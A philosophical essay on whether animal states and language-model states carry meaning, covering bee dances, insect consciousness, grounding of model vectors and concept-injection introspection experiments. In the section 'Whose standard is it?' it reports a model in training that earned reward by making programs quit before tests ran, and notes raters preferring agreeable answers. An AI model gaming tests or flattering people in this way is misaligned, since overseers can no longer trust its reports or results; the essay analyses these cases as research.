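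In another situation, digger wasps clearly do use what they found on an earlier visit. Baerends studied wasps that look after several nests at once. A wasp visits a nest without bringing food, and the number of caterpillars and the size of the larva she finds affect how much she brings there for the rest of that day and even the next. Baerends showed this by replacing the natural nests with plaster ones whose contents he could change. Even if the visit only sets the strength of an urge to bring food, the wasp would need a separate setting for each nest. If somebody took the caterpillars away after her visit, the setting would no longer match the nest, and the larva might go hungry.

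### Dances, tunnels and displaced bees

Bees can learn from a waggle dance where to fly for food. The biologist Adrian Wenner defended a version of the simplest alternative for many years, that bees smell the flowers on the dancer and then look for the same smell outside. In 2005 Joe Riley and colleagues tested this by using radar to track bees that had followed a dance for an unscented feeder. Most flew to the right area but couldn't find the feeder. The researchers also carried some bees up to 250 meters away before releasing them. These bees flew the course that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder and ended up somewhere with no food, so they can't have been following a smell.

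These bees went to the wrong place, although the dance had been correct. Perhaps a bee that follows a dance remembers something like an order to fly 200 meters east, which can't be false. Or perhaps she remembers that there is food 200 meters east of the hive. That memory would be true, and she would be mistaken about where she started. Millikan thinks that such simple signals are both descriptions of the world and orders.

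The later flights of displaced bees may help to show whether bees use more than a flight instruction. Randolf Menzel and colleagues found in 2005 that displaced bees first fly the wrong course and search around, but then often fly straight home. In 2023 Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues reported that bees that had only followed a dance also seemed to correct themselves. After flying the course from the dance, they tended to search in the direction of the real food, which an order to fly east wouldn't explain.

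Menzel thinks bees have a map in their heads. In 2014 his group used an anesthetic to shift bees' internal clocks, which should mislead a bee that relies on the sun, but the bees still found their way home. Critics replied that a bee could do this without a map, by matching the skyline to views it had memorized near the hive. Even under this simpler explanation, the bee uses a stored view to find its way, and that view would mislead it if somebody cut down the trees.

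A bee's dance can indicate the wrong distance. Bees judge how far they have flown by how much scenery has streamed past them. In 2000 Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues made bees fly through a tunnel with patterned walls so close that the pattern streamed past very quickly. After six meters of tunnel, the bees danced much as they would after flying nearly 200 meters outdoors. In a similar experiment the following year, other bees followed such dances and searched much too far away.

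On Millikan's theory, these dances were mistaken, because the bees that followed them needed to know where the food was. Neander's approach to the frog suggests instead that the dances were about how much scenery streamed past the dancer, in which case they were accurate. But measuring moving scenery is useful to bees because it helps them reach food, and only Millikan's answer explains why these bees went hungry.

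### Bumblebees at narrow gaps

Adult bumblebees from the same nest vary a lot in size, so a gap that is easy for one may be too narrow for another. In 2020 Sridhar Ravi and colleagues put a wall with an adjustable gap in a tunnel that bumblebees had learned to fly through. When the gap was narrow, the bees flew from side to side in front of it and then turned their bodies as they went through. *Information Is Where You Find It* explains that a bee's body is only half as long as its wingspan, so a bee that flies sideways can get through a much smaller gap. How long each bee hesitated and how far it turned depended on the width of the gap relative to its own wingspan.

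This could mean that a bee represents its own size, but it isn't clear that it needs a separate state for that. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* points out that when a bee moves sideways, the edges of the gap sweep across its eyes, and this motion indicates how wide the gap is. The bee then needs only a threshold for turning, and it could have learned the right one by bumping into things. An adult bee's wings don't grow, so the threshold could stay the same and suit the bee's size without representing it.

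We could find out more by slightly lengthening the bee's wingtips, which would presumably make it misjudge gaps at first. If it then corrected itself only at gaps like those it had already hit, it probably has a threshold for that task. If one collision changed how it behaved in quite different places, such as the nest entrance, it would be more reasonable to say that the bee represents its own size. In either case, the bee can misjudge whether it will fit, and may damage its wings as a result.

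### Bees that decline to choose

In 2013 Clint Perry and Andrew Barron gave honeybees a choice between visual patterns. The right choice brought sugar and the wrong one brought a bitter liquid, but a bee could also leave without choosing. Bees left more often when the patterns were hard to tell apart, and this improved their success rate. They also left without choosing in a new task. Bees might therefore monitor how uncertain they are, as Hampton's monkeys seemed to do when they skipped memory tests.

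But the bees could see the patterns before deciding whether to leave, so they may have expected less from the difficult ones, like the animals that skipped screens of medium density. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* supports this explanation. In one of its tests, 20 bees saw patterns that had sometimes brought a reward and sometimes a punishment during training, and they rejected these patterns more often than they accepted them. A bee that leaves because it has mixed expectations can be wrong about what it would have got, but it doesn't need a state about its own knowledge.

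The bees also opted out in a new task, which counts slightly against this explanation because they hadn't learned which of the new patterns to avoid. But if the new patterns also produced mixed expectations, the same habit of leaving would work again. Perry and Barron accepted that simple learning might explain their results. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* reports that monkeys typically need many hundreds of trials before they opt out strategically, which also gives them plenty of time to learn which trials go badly. A better test would make bees decide before they see the patterns, as Hampton's monkeys did.

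### From a moving body to experience

In 2016 Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects probably have experiences. Their argument doesn't rely on how clever insects are. It starts from a theory of the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who noticed that some children born with almost no cortex still seem to be awake, recognize people and enjoy things. Merker concluded that the basic capacity for experience depends on the midbrain, an older part of the brain. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

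1. In vertebrates, the midbrain combines information about the surroundings, the body's position and movements, and the animal's needs into one model of a moving body in space.
2. Having such a model is enough for a basic kind of experience.
3. The insect brain, especially the central region that includes the fly's compass, builds a model of the same kind.
4. So insects have a basic kind of experience.

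Barron and Klein contrast insects with the tiny roundworm *C. elegans*. A hungry worm moves around more, but there is little sign that it looks for food where it found some before. Ants and bees routinely do this.

Work on flies since 2016 has strengthened the third step by showing how the brain combines an insect's heading with its goal. Critics have mostly attacked the second step. Many neuroscientists think human experience depends on the cortex. They doubt that the children Merker described are conscious, or suspect that the remaining parts of the children's cortex make them conscious. Even if the midbrain is enough for experience in a human, that may be because of how its cells work or how they are connected, and not because of the model it builds.

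*The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes another common reply, that insects are "natural zombies". We could build a robot that does everything an insect does, and we wouldn't think it was conscious. Some robot vacuum cleaners already map a house, track their position on the map, and return to a charger when their batteries are low. This is a good objection to the claim that any model of a moving body is enough. Barron and Klein could answer that the vacuum cleaner's model is much poorer than a bee's and isn't unified in the right way, but they would then have to explain what the right way is without just describing brains.

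The robot argument also has a weakness, because our confidence that a robot isn't conscious comes largely from knowing how simple current robots are. If a robot did everything a bee does for the same kinds of reasons, somebody who accepts Merker's theory would think it was conscious too. The critics can't assume that such a robot isn't conscious, since that is what the two sides disagree about.

Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, rely less on a single theory and review evidence about emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and how insects distinguish themselves from other things. For example, as *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* recounts, male fruit flies that have had no chance to mate seek out alcohol, although it shortens their lives. Chittka and colleagues accept that this evidence doesn't make insect consciousness certain.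 Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, goes further and says that no available experiment can show whether insects are conscious. Methods for studying consciousness in humans start from people's own reports, and theories based on those methods differ on whether consciousness needs particular brain structures.

### Four standards for a honeybee

Bees clearly meet the standard set by theories that base meaning on function. A dance that sends bees to an empty field has failed at its function, whether or not any person judges it a failure. A bee's memory of where the flowers are can fail in the same way, and so may a fly's heading signal and a wasp's record of her nests.

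Theories based on self-maintenance give a more complicated answer. If we scrambled the foragers' memories of where the best flowers were, most would still get home, where they could eat the colony's honey. Each bee might live about as long as before, but the colony might starve the following winter. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, much of the semantic information about flowers therefore belongs to the colony. A bee's memory of where the hive is matters to the bee as well, because a lost bee soon runs out of fuel. An individual bee can meet Bickhard's requirement more easily, since a bee that finds no nectar where it expected some will search nearby and eventually go elsewhere. Other bees can also benefit from one bee's failure. According to *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, a bee that a predator has attacked at a food source will stop other bees from dancing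 to advertise that source.

There is much less evidence that a bee can monitor its own states. The bees that opted out may have been responding to the patterns rather than to their own uncertainty. No experiment shows that a bee understands that a memory could be false. If Davidson is right that belief requires this understanding, bees have no beliefs.

The evidence about consciousness is mixed. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which scientists and philosophers began signing in 2024, says there is a realistic possibility that insects are conscious, although *Phenomenal interface theory* objects that lists of behavioral signs don't explain how or why they would be. Direct tests for pain in honeybees have found little evidence of it. In the study that describes bees stopping dances, injured bees could also choose between plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine. Bees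 that had lost part of a leg drank more of both, but they didn't shift their preference toward the morphine. They may have felt no pain, or morphine may not relieve pain in bees. So if all meaning comes from experience, we don't yet know whether a dance means anything to the bees that follow it.

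## What do trained neural networks have?

A language model will answer questions about its own states in fluent English, whereas nobody can ask a bee what a dance means to her. Engineers can also read and change any number inside the model. But the model learned how to describe a mind from people's writing, and the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

### From text to numbers and back

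A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Most current models are transformers, which go on to adjust each vector to fit its context. Grindrod describes the main step, called attention. Suppose, to simplify, that each vector has two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1) and "furry" as (2, 0). To decide how much each word in "furry bat" should count, the model multiplies its vector by that of "bat", number by number, and adds the results. This gives 2 for "furry" and 2 for "bat" itself, so each gets half the weight:

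½(2, 0) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)

"Bat" has moved toward the animals. After "wooden", at (0, 2), it would have moved to (0.5, 1.5). A real model has thousands of numbers in each vector, learns how to transform the vectors before comparing them, and repeats the process in many layers. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "Paris" a probability of ¼ after "The capital of France is", and the training text continues with "Paris", its error is −log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. Training adjusts the model's connections, or weights, to reduce such errors over a vast amount of text. To generate text, the model's software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

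Whether the sentences a neural network produces mean anything and whether its internal states do are questions that may have different answers. A photocopied letter means what the original meant, but nothing in the copier is about the letter's subject. Conversely, the signal that makes a frog snap seems to be about something, even though frogs don't produce sentences.

### Do the sentences mean anything?

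Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give this argument:

1. Words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have such intentions and beliefs.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

They support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Yet most people would judge that what she said is false. So what "bat" meant depended on what she had in mind, not just on the most sensible interpretation. The same is true of other words, because any string of letters could belong to many languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada,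 so we need to know which kind of English a speaker is using.

Sita doesn't have to think about any of this. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, her intention can be just the fact that her concept of the mammal, not her concept of the sports equipment, led her to say "bat".

They support the second premise by describing how models work. A model's tokens reflect which sequences of characters are common, not which ones have meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they argue that nothing inside it registers that its vectors stand for language. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector in both senses, so the vector can't distinguish the two meanings as Sita's two concepts do.

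The claim about "bat" is true only of the input vector. Attention changes that vector to fit the context, and the changed vectors determine what the model writes next. This removes one reason for denying that the model has a concept of bats, though it doesn't show that the model has one. The point about tokens is also weak, because the nerves from our ears carry electrical pulses that aren't labeled as language either.

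Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, that has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. If people wrote the same texts in English*, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to what sentences mean. But a coin detector's state Q can mean something different in Panama than in the United States, even though the detector has the same parts in both places. If meaning depends partly on a system's surroundings, the states of two models with identical weights can also differ in meaning.

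The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do think this, and they reject the first premise. On their view, a system can refer to whatever is "the dominant causal source of a set of information" it received in training, whether or not it intends to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a similar view with the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She can refer to Peano, though she knows nothing true about him, because she got his name from people who used it for him, just as language models got their words from people.

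Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. If Lucy names her pet aardvark "Peano", she isn't talking about the mathematician when she uses the name. They also point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the most famous source of the name in the training data is a boxer, a model that tells a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Attention helps a little, since it can distinguish a name in a bank letter from the same name in a boxing report. But the customer may not have been in the training data, so a theory based only on training can't explain how the model refers to him.

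Grindrod's solution is to look for meaning in the model's words instead of looking for thoughts in the model. A theory of mental content has to explain how a state gets its meaning in the first place, whereas a word already belongs to a language. He uses Gareth Evans's account of names, on which some people know the bearer of a name and keep the practice of using it going, while others merely pick it up, as most of us have with "Peano". Grindrod thinks a model can use names in the second way but not the first. He also applies Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word has a function because past uses of it served both speakers and hearers.

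It seems to me that a model's outputs get their meaning from how people use the words, as a number in a spreadsheet does. If a model writes "The firm owes $48,000", the sentence is true or false depending on the firm's debts, whether or not the model has a belief about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that such text has only "ersatz" meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they compare it to a sentence that an ant accidentally traces in the sand. But the ant's trail looks like English by chance, whereas the model's sentence has its form because of how English speakers use those words. The sentence could still mean that the firm owes $48,000 without meaning anything to the model, because its meaning comes from those speakers.

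The impression that there is someone behind the words is poor evidence that there is. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call it "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People had the same impression of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance may only make the illusion stronger.

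### Meaning from relations between states

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) argues that even mechanical symbol manipulation involves a little meaning, because the machine has to identify each symbol and its place in a string. But Searle never denied that the man in the Chinese room can do this by shape alone.

A more promising idea is that a model's states get their meaning from their relations to one another. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps that are made of glass, too small to see, or made by ants out of scent. No picture or list of stamps covers all of these, but each is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, the concept's meaning lies mainly in its connections with paying, letters and delivery,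 and a model whose states are connected in the same way has at least part of that meaning.

Models can learn such connections from text alone. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the vectors for color words share some of the structure of human color perception, so red is closer to orange than to green. Piantadosi and Hill use this approach to answer a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut because it has never encountered one. Piantadosi and Hill reply that it lacks only part of the concept, just as people had a concept of water before they knew it was H₂O. They don't claim that models have everything people have, and they treat reference to real objects as one part of meaning that some concepts need.

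However, because of Newman's problem, relations between states can't by themselves determine what the states are about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem even for "and", since a circuit can follow its truth table while the circuit's two values stand for bright and dim instead of true and false. A network with millions of relations has far fewer good interpretations than one circuit, as Piantadosi and Hill could reply, but this doesn't explain how a state could be wrong.

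We also need to know whether the model uses the relations, since a researcher can often find structure that makes no difference to the system. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so the rest of the network was using the features that the researchers had interpreted.

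In the other experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it any pictures or rules. They could work out from its internal activity which squares held which pieces. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. This is a good example of what Shea requires, a structural correspondence that the system uses to perform a task. It is less clear that the states are about a board, because the network's task was to continue lists of moves and it never encountered a board.

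### The vector grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad compared early AI systems to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, who can only go from one unknown symbol to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether models that go from vector to vector are any better off. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

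- connecting a state to something in the world
- connecting it to sensory or motor states
- connecting it to other words
- agreeing with a partner in conversation about what words mean
- connecting it to stored facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the first can solve the problem, since the others connect representations with more representations. They conclude that a model doesn't need senses to refer to things, and that having senses isn't enough, though many people assume that a camera would help. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its vector for "football" would be connected with grass, shouting and kicking. But the network would still only be predicting recordings, so something else would have to make the vector about football.

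On their view, it does need a suitable causal connection to the things and a history that gives its states a function. The causal connection can go through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard from people who have. A language model is also connected to things through other people.

The function is harder to find. If the training data contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that predicts "Sydney" there has predicted correctly, because training scores the prediction against the text, not against the facts about Australia. If a model were trained only this way, it is hard to see how its false statements could be errors about Australia.

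Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the model to give answers that the second network scores highly. They argue that because the scores depend partly on whether answers fit the facts, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and so misrepresents Australia if it still answers "Sydney".

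They suggest a prompt can have a similar effect for a short time. For example, a few pairs of color names and color codes can set a task, and whether the next answer is right depends on the colors. This is less convincing, because the weights don't change and the person who wrote the prompt supplied the standard for a right answer.

Even if a model as a whole has the function of producing true statements, it doesn't follow that any particular vector in it is about Canberra. To establish that a vector is about Canberra, we would have to show that it helps the model give true answers because of how it relates to Canberra. The experiment with Dallas is the right kind of evidence, though nobody has done anything similar for more than a tiny fraction of a model's states.

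In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that the relevant kind of grounding is a connection to the world but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands anything.

### Whose standard is it?

People who rate answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney". In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Truth helped the model get high scores only when it affected what raters thought. So perhaps the model's function is to produce answers that raters approve of, in which case "Sydney" is not an error. There is a similar dispute over the frog, whose ancestors got food by snapping at small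 dark things.

Other kinds of training avoid this problem. When a model learns to write programs, the reward can depend on whether the program passes a set of tests, which isn't a matter of opinion. But engineers chose the tests, so we might still suspect that the function is borrowed from them, just as a spreadsheet's function is borrowed from its designers.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an incident that suggests otherwise. A model in training learned to earn the reward by making a program quit before all its tests had run. The engineers wanted working programs, so by their standard this was a failure. But the model kept using the trick because the reward had strengthened it. The trick therefore had a function that nobody intended, as going to the charger did for Shea's robot.

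I think this shows that training can produce functions that aren't borrowed from the trainers, though they may not be the functions we would like models to have. For example, an internal state that helped the model make programs exit early may be about the tests, even if the model writes that it wants to help.

A reward changes a model's weights, and the changed weights produce different text, so a reward doesn't depend on a label as the simulated forager's fuel does. A critic could still object that a reward is only a number, whereas the robot's charger kept it running. On Shea's theory, this difference doesn't matter, because learning from feedback is enough for a state to have meaning. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, information is meaningful to a system only if it helps the system keep existing. What a model has stored about Australia doesn't meet that condition, because the file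 that contains the model's weights would last just as long if we scrambled it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that transformers have only derived intentionality. He compares them to a thermometer, which can malfunction but can't be mistaken. One of his reasons is that training to predict text rewards statistical patterns, not truth. But the same reasoning would deny meaning to the frog's signal, which natural selection produced by rewarding reproduction, not the detection of flies. He extends his view to models that also process images, because they often rely too heavily on text, and to models that write out steps of reasoning, because the steps come from the same prediction process.

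Keshet also applies a more demanding standard, the ability to take on a commitment. A person who makes a promise can recognize it as hers and admit it if she breaks it. He thinks a model has no point of view from which it could do this, and that picking tokens at random adds unpredictability but not choice. He may well be right about current models. But a frog can't make promises either, so the standard tests for responsibility and not for the simplest kinds of content.

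### What lasts between conversations

A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. The activity that produces each token is brief, and anything that carries over is in the text so far, in stored results, or in the weights. Ma and Kanai conclude that a standard transformer chatbot doesn't meet their condition C2 from one session to the next, because it has no ongoing set of variables that constrain one another. Complex processing within a session doesn't change this, because the next session starts afresh.

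This verdict doesn't cover what happens within a session, where each word the model produces affects the words that follow. It also concerns candidates for consciousness, and a state can have content without lasting. Under integrated information theory, a transformer faces a problem even within a single run, because signals travel only forward.

In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have become more multimodal since 2023 and that people more often build them into systems that use tools. Such a system might write a program, run it, get an error message and try something else. It would then be responding to its own failure, as Bickhard requires, although it has no need to keep itself going. If it saves a note about what went wrong, the note can affect its next session.

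### Planting a thought in a model

An error message comes from outside the model. To test whether a model can report on its own activity, researchers have planted something in that activity and then asked about it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an early version of which appeared in 2025. For example, he recorded a model's activity for text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for similar text in ordinary letters. The difference is a vector, v, that goes with capitals or shouting. He then added it to the activity, h, in one layer while the model was answering an unrelated question:

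h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. He had told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. On control trials he injected nothing.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, it both detected the injection and identified the concept in about 20 percent of trials, and other models did worse. It usually missed weak injections, while strong ones could make its answers incoherent.

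Opus 4.1 reported an injection of "shouting" before it had written anything about loudness. The timing matters because a model with a large enough injection will start to write about shouting, and it could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Lindsey concludes from the timing that the detection must depend on the model's internal activity. He also checked whether the injections made "yes" more likely in general, by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found that they didn't.

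A 20 percent detection rate is low, and overall accuracy makes it hard to interpret. If half the trials are controls, a model that detects 20 percent of the injections with no false alarms is right on 60 percent of all trials, while a model that always outputs "no" is right on 50 percent. The lack of false alarms is therefore more impressive than the overall accuracy.

Naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" in almost any sentence, including one about what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore scores the two separately, and an answer that reports an injected thought but names an unrelated concept counts as detection without identification. In the open-weight models it studied, detection depended on many parts of the network and appeared only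 after the later stages of training. Disabling the activity associated with refusing requests raised detection by about 50 percentage points, so a model's denial that it detects anything may partly reflect how a company trained it to talk.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) suggests that models detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. The tested models could often tell that something had happened, but when they guessed the concept wrong, they tended to name common, concrete words such as "apple". If models generally work this way, the state they respond to is something like "unusual activity", and they arrive at the concept in some other way.

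A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation and later asked the model about it. They started its reply with "The answer is" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". At first the model almost always favored "no", though signs of detection appeared in its middle layers and faded toward the final ones. When the researchers added a document about how introspection could work, the detection rate rose from under 1 percent to nearly 40 percent, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point. Suggestion alone can't easily explain this, because it should have increased false alarms as much. But the improvement also shows how much a model's report depends on the text around the question.

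In one test in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models answer 1 if they believe no thought was injected and 2 if they believe one was. A model that registered any kind of disturbance could report it only by answering 2. A fairer test would include disturbances with different causes, such as random noise or a strange sentence in the prompt, and ask the model to tell them apart.

### Access without understanding

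In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for writing it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activity and not just on the text, although the reason was made up.

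Models also give false explanations when nobody has interfered with them. When Anthropic's researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from its way of adding. We should therefore believe a model's report only when we can check it against its internal computation. The false explanation doesn't prove that models never have access to their states, since people often misdescribe their own thinking too.

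The injection experiments check this and show that a planted state can cause a roughly accurate report. A router also responds to the age of its own routes, and nobody thinks it understands them. Models can do this more generally, because researchers can inject many different concepts and ask about them in ordinary language. But to treat a planted state as a thought that might be mistaken, a model would have to do more than report it when asked. Suppose we planted the concept of Sydney while a model was answering a question about Australia's capital. If it noticed the interference without any hint, treated its first answer as unreliable, and checked the facts, it would be using information about its own state to correct a belief about the world. The monkeys that skipped memory tests did part of this.

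Inferring experience from these reports is even harder. A person who says "I notice a strange thought" is usually describing something she is aware of. A model has learned from millions of such sentences when people use those words, and its later training may have taught it to claim or deny feelings. The experiments measure whether a change inside the model affects what it writes, which could happen whether or not the model experiences anything.
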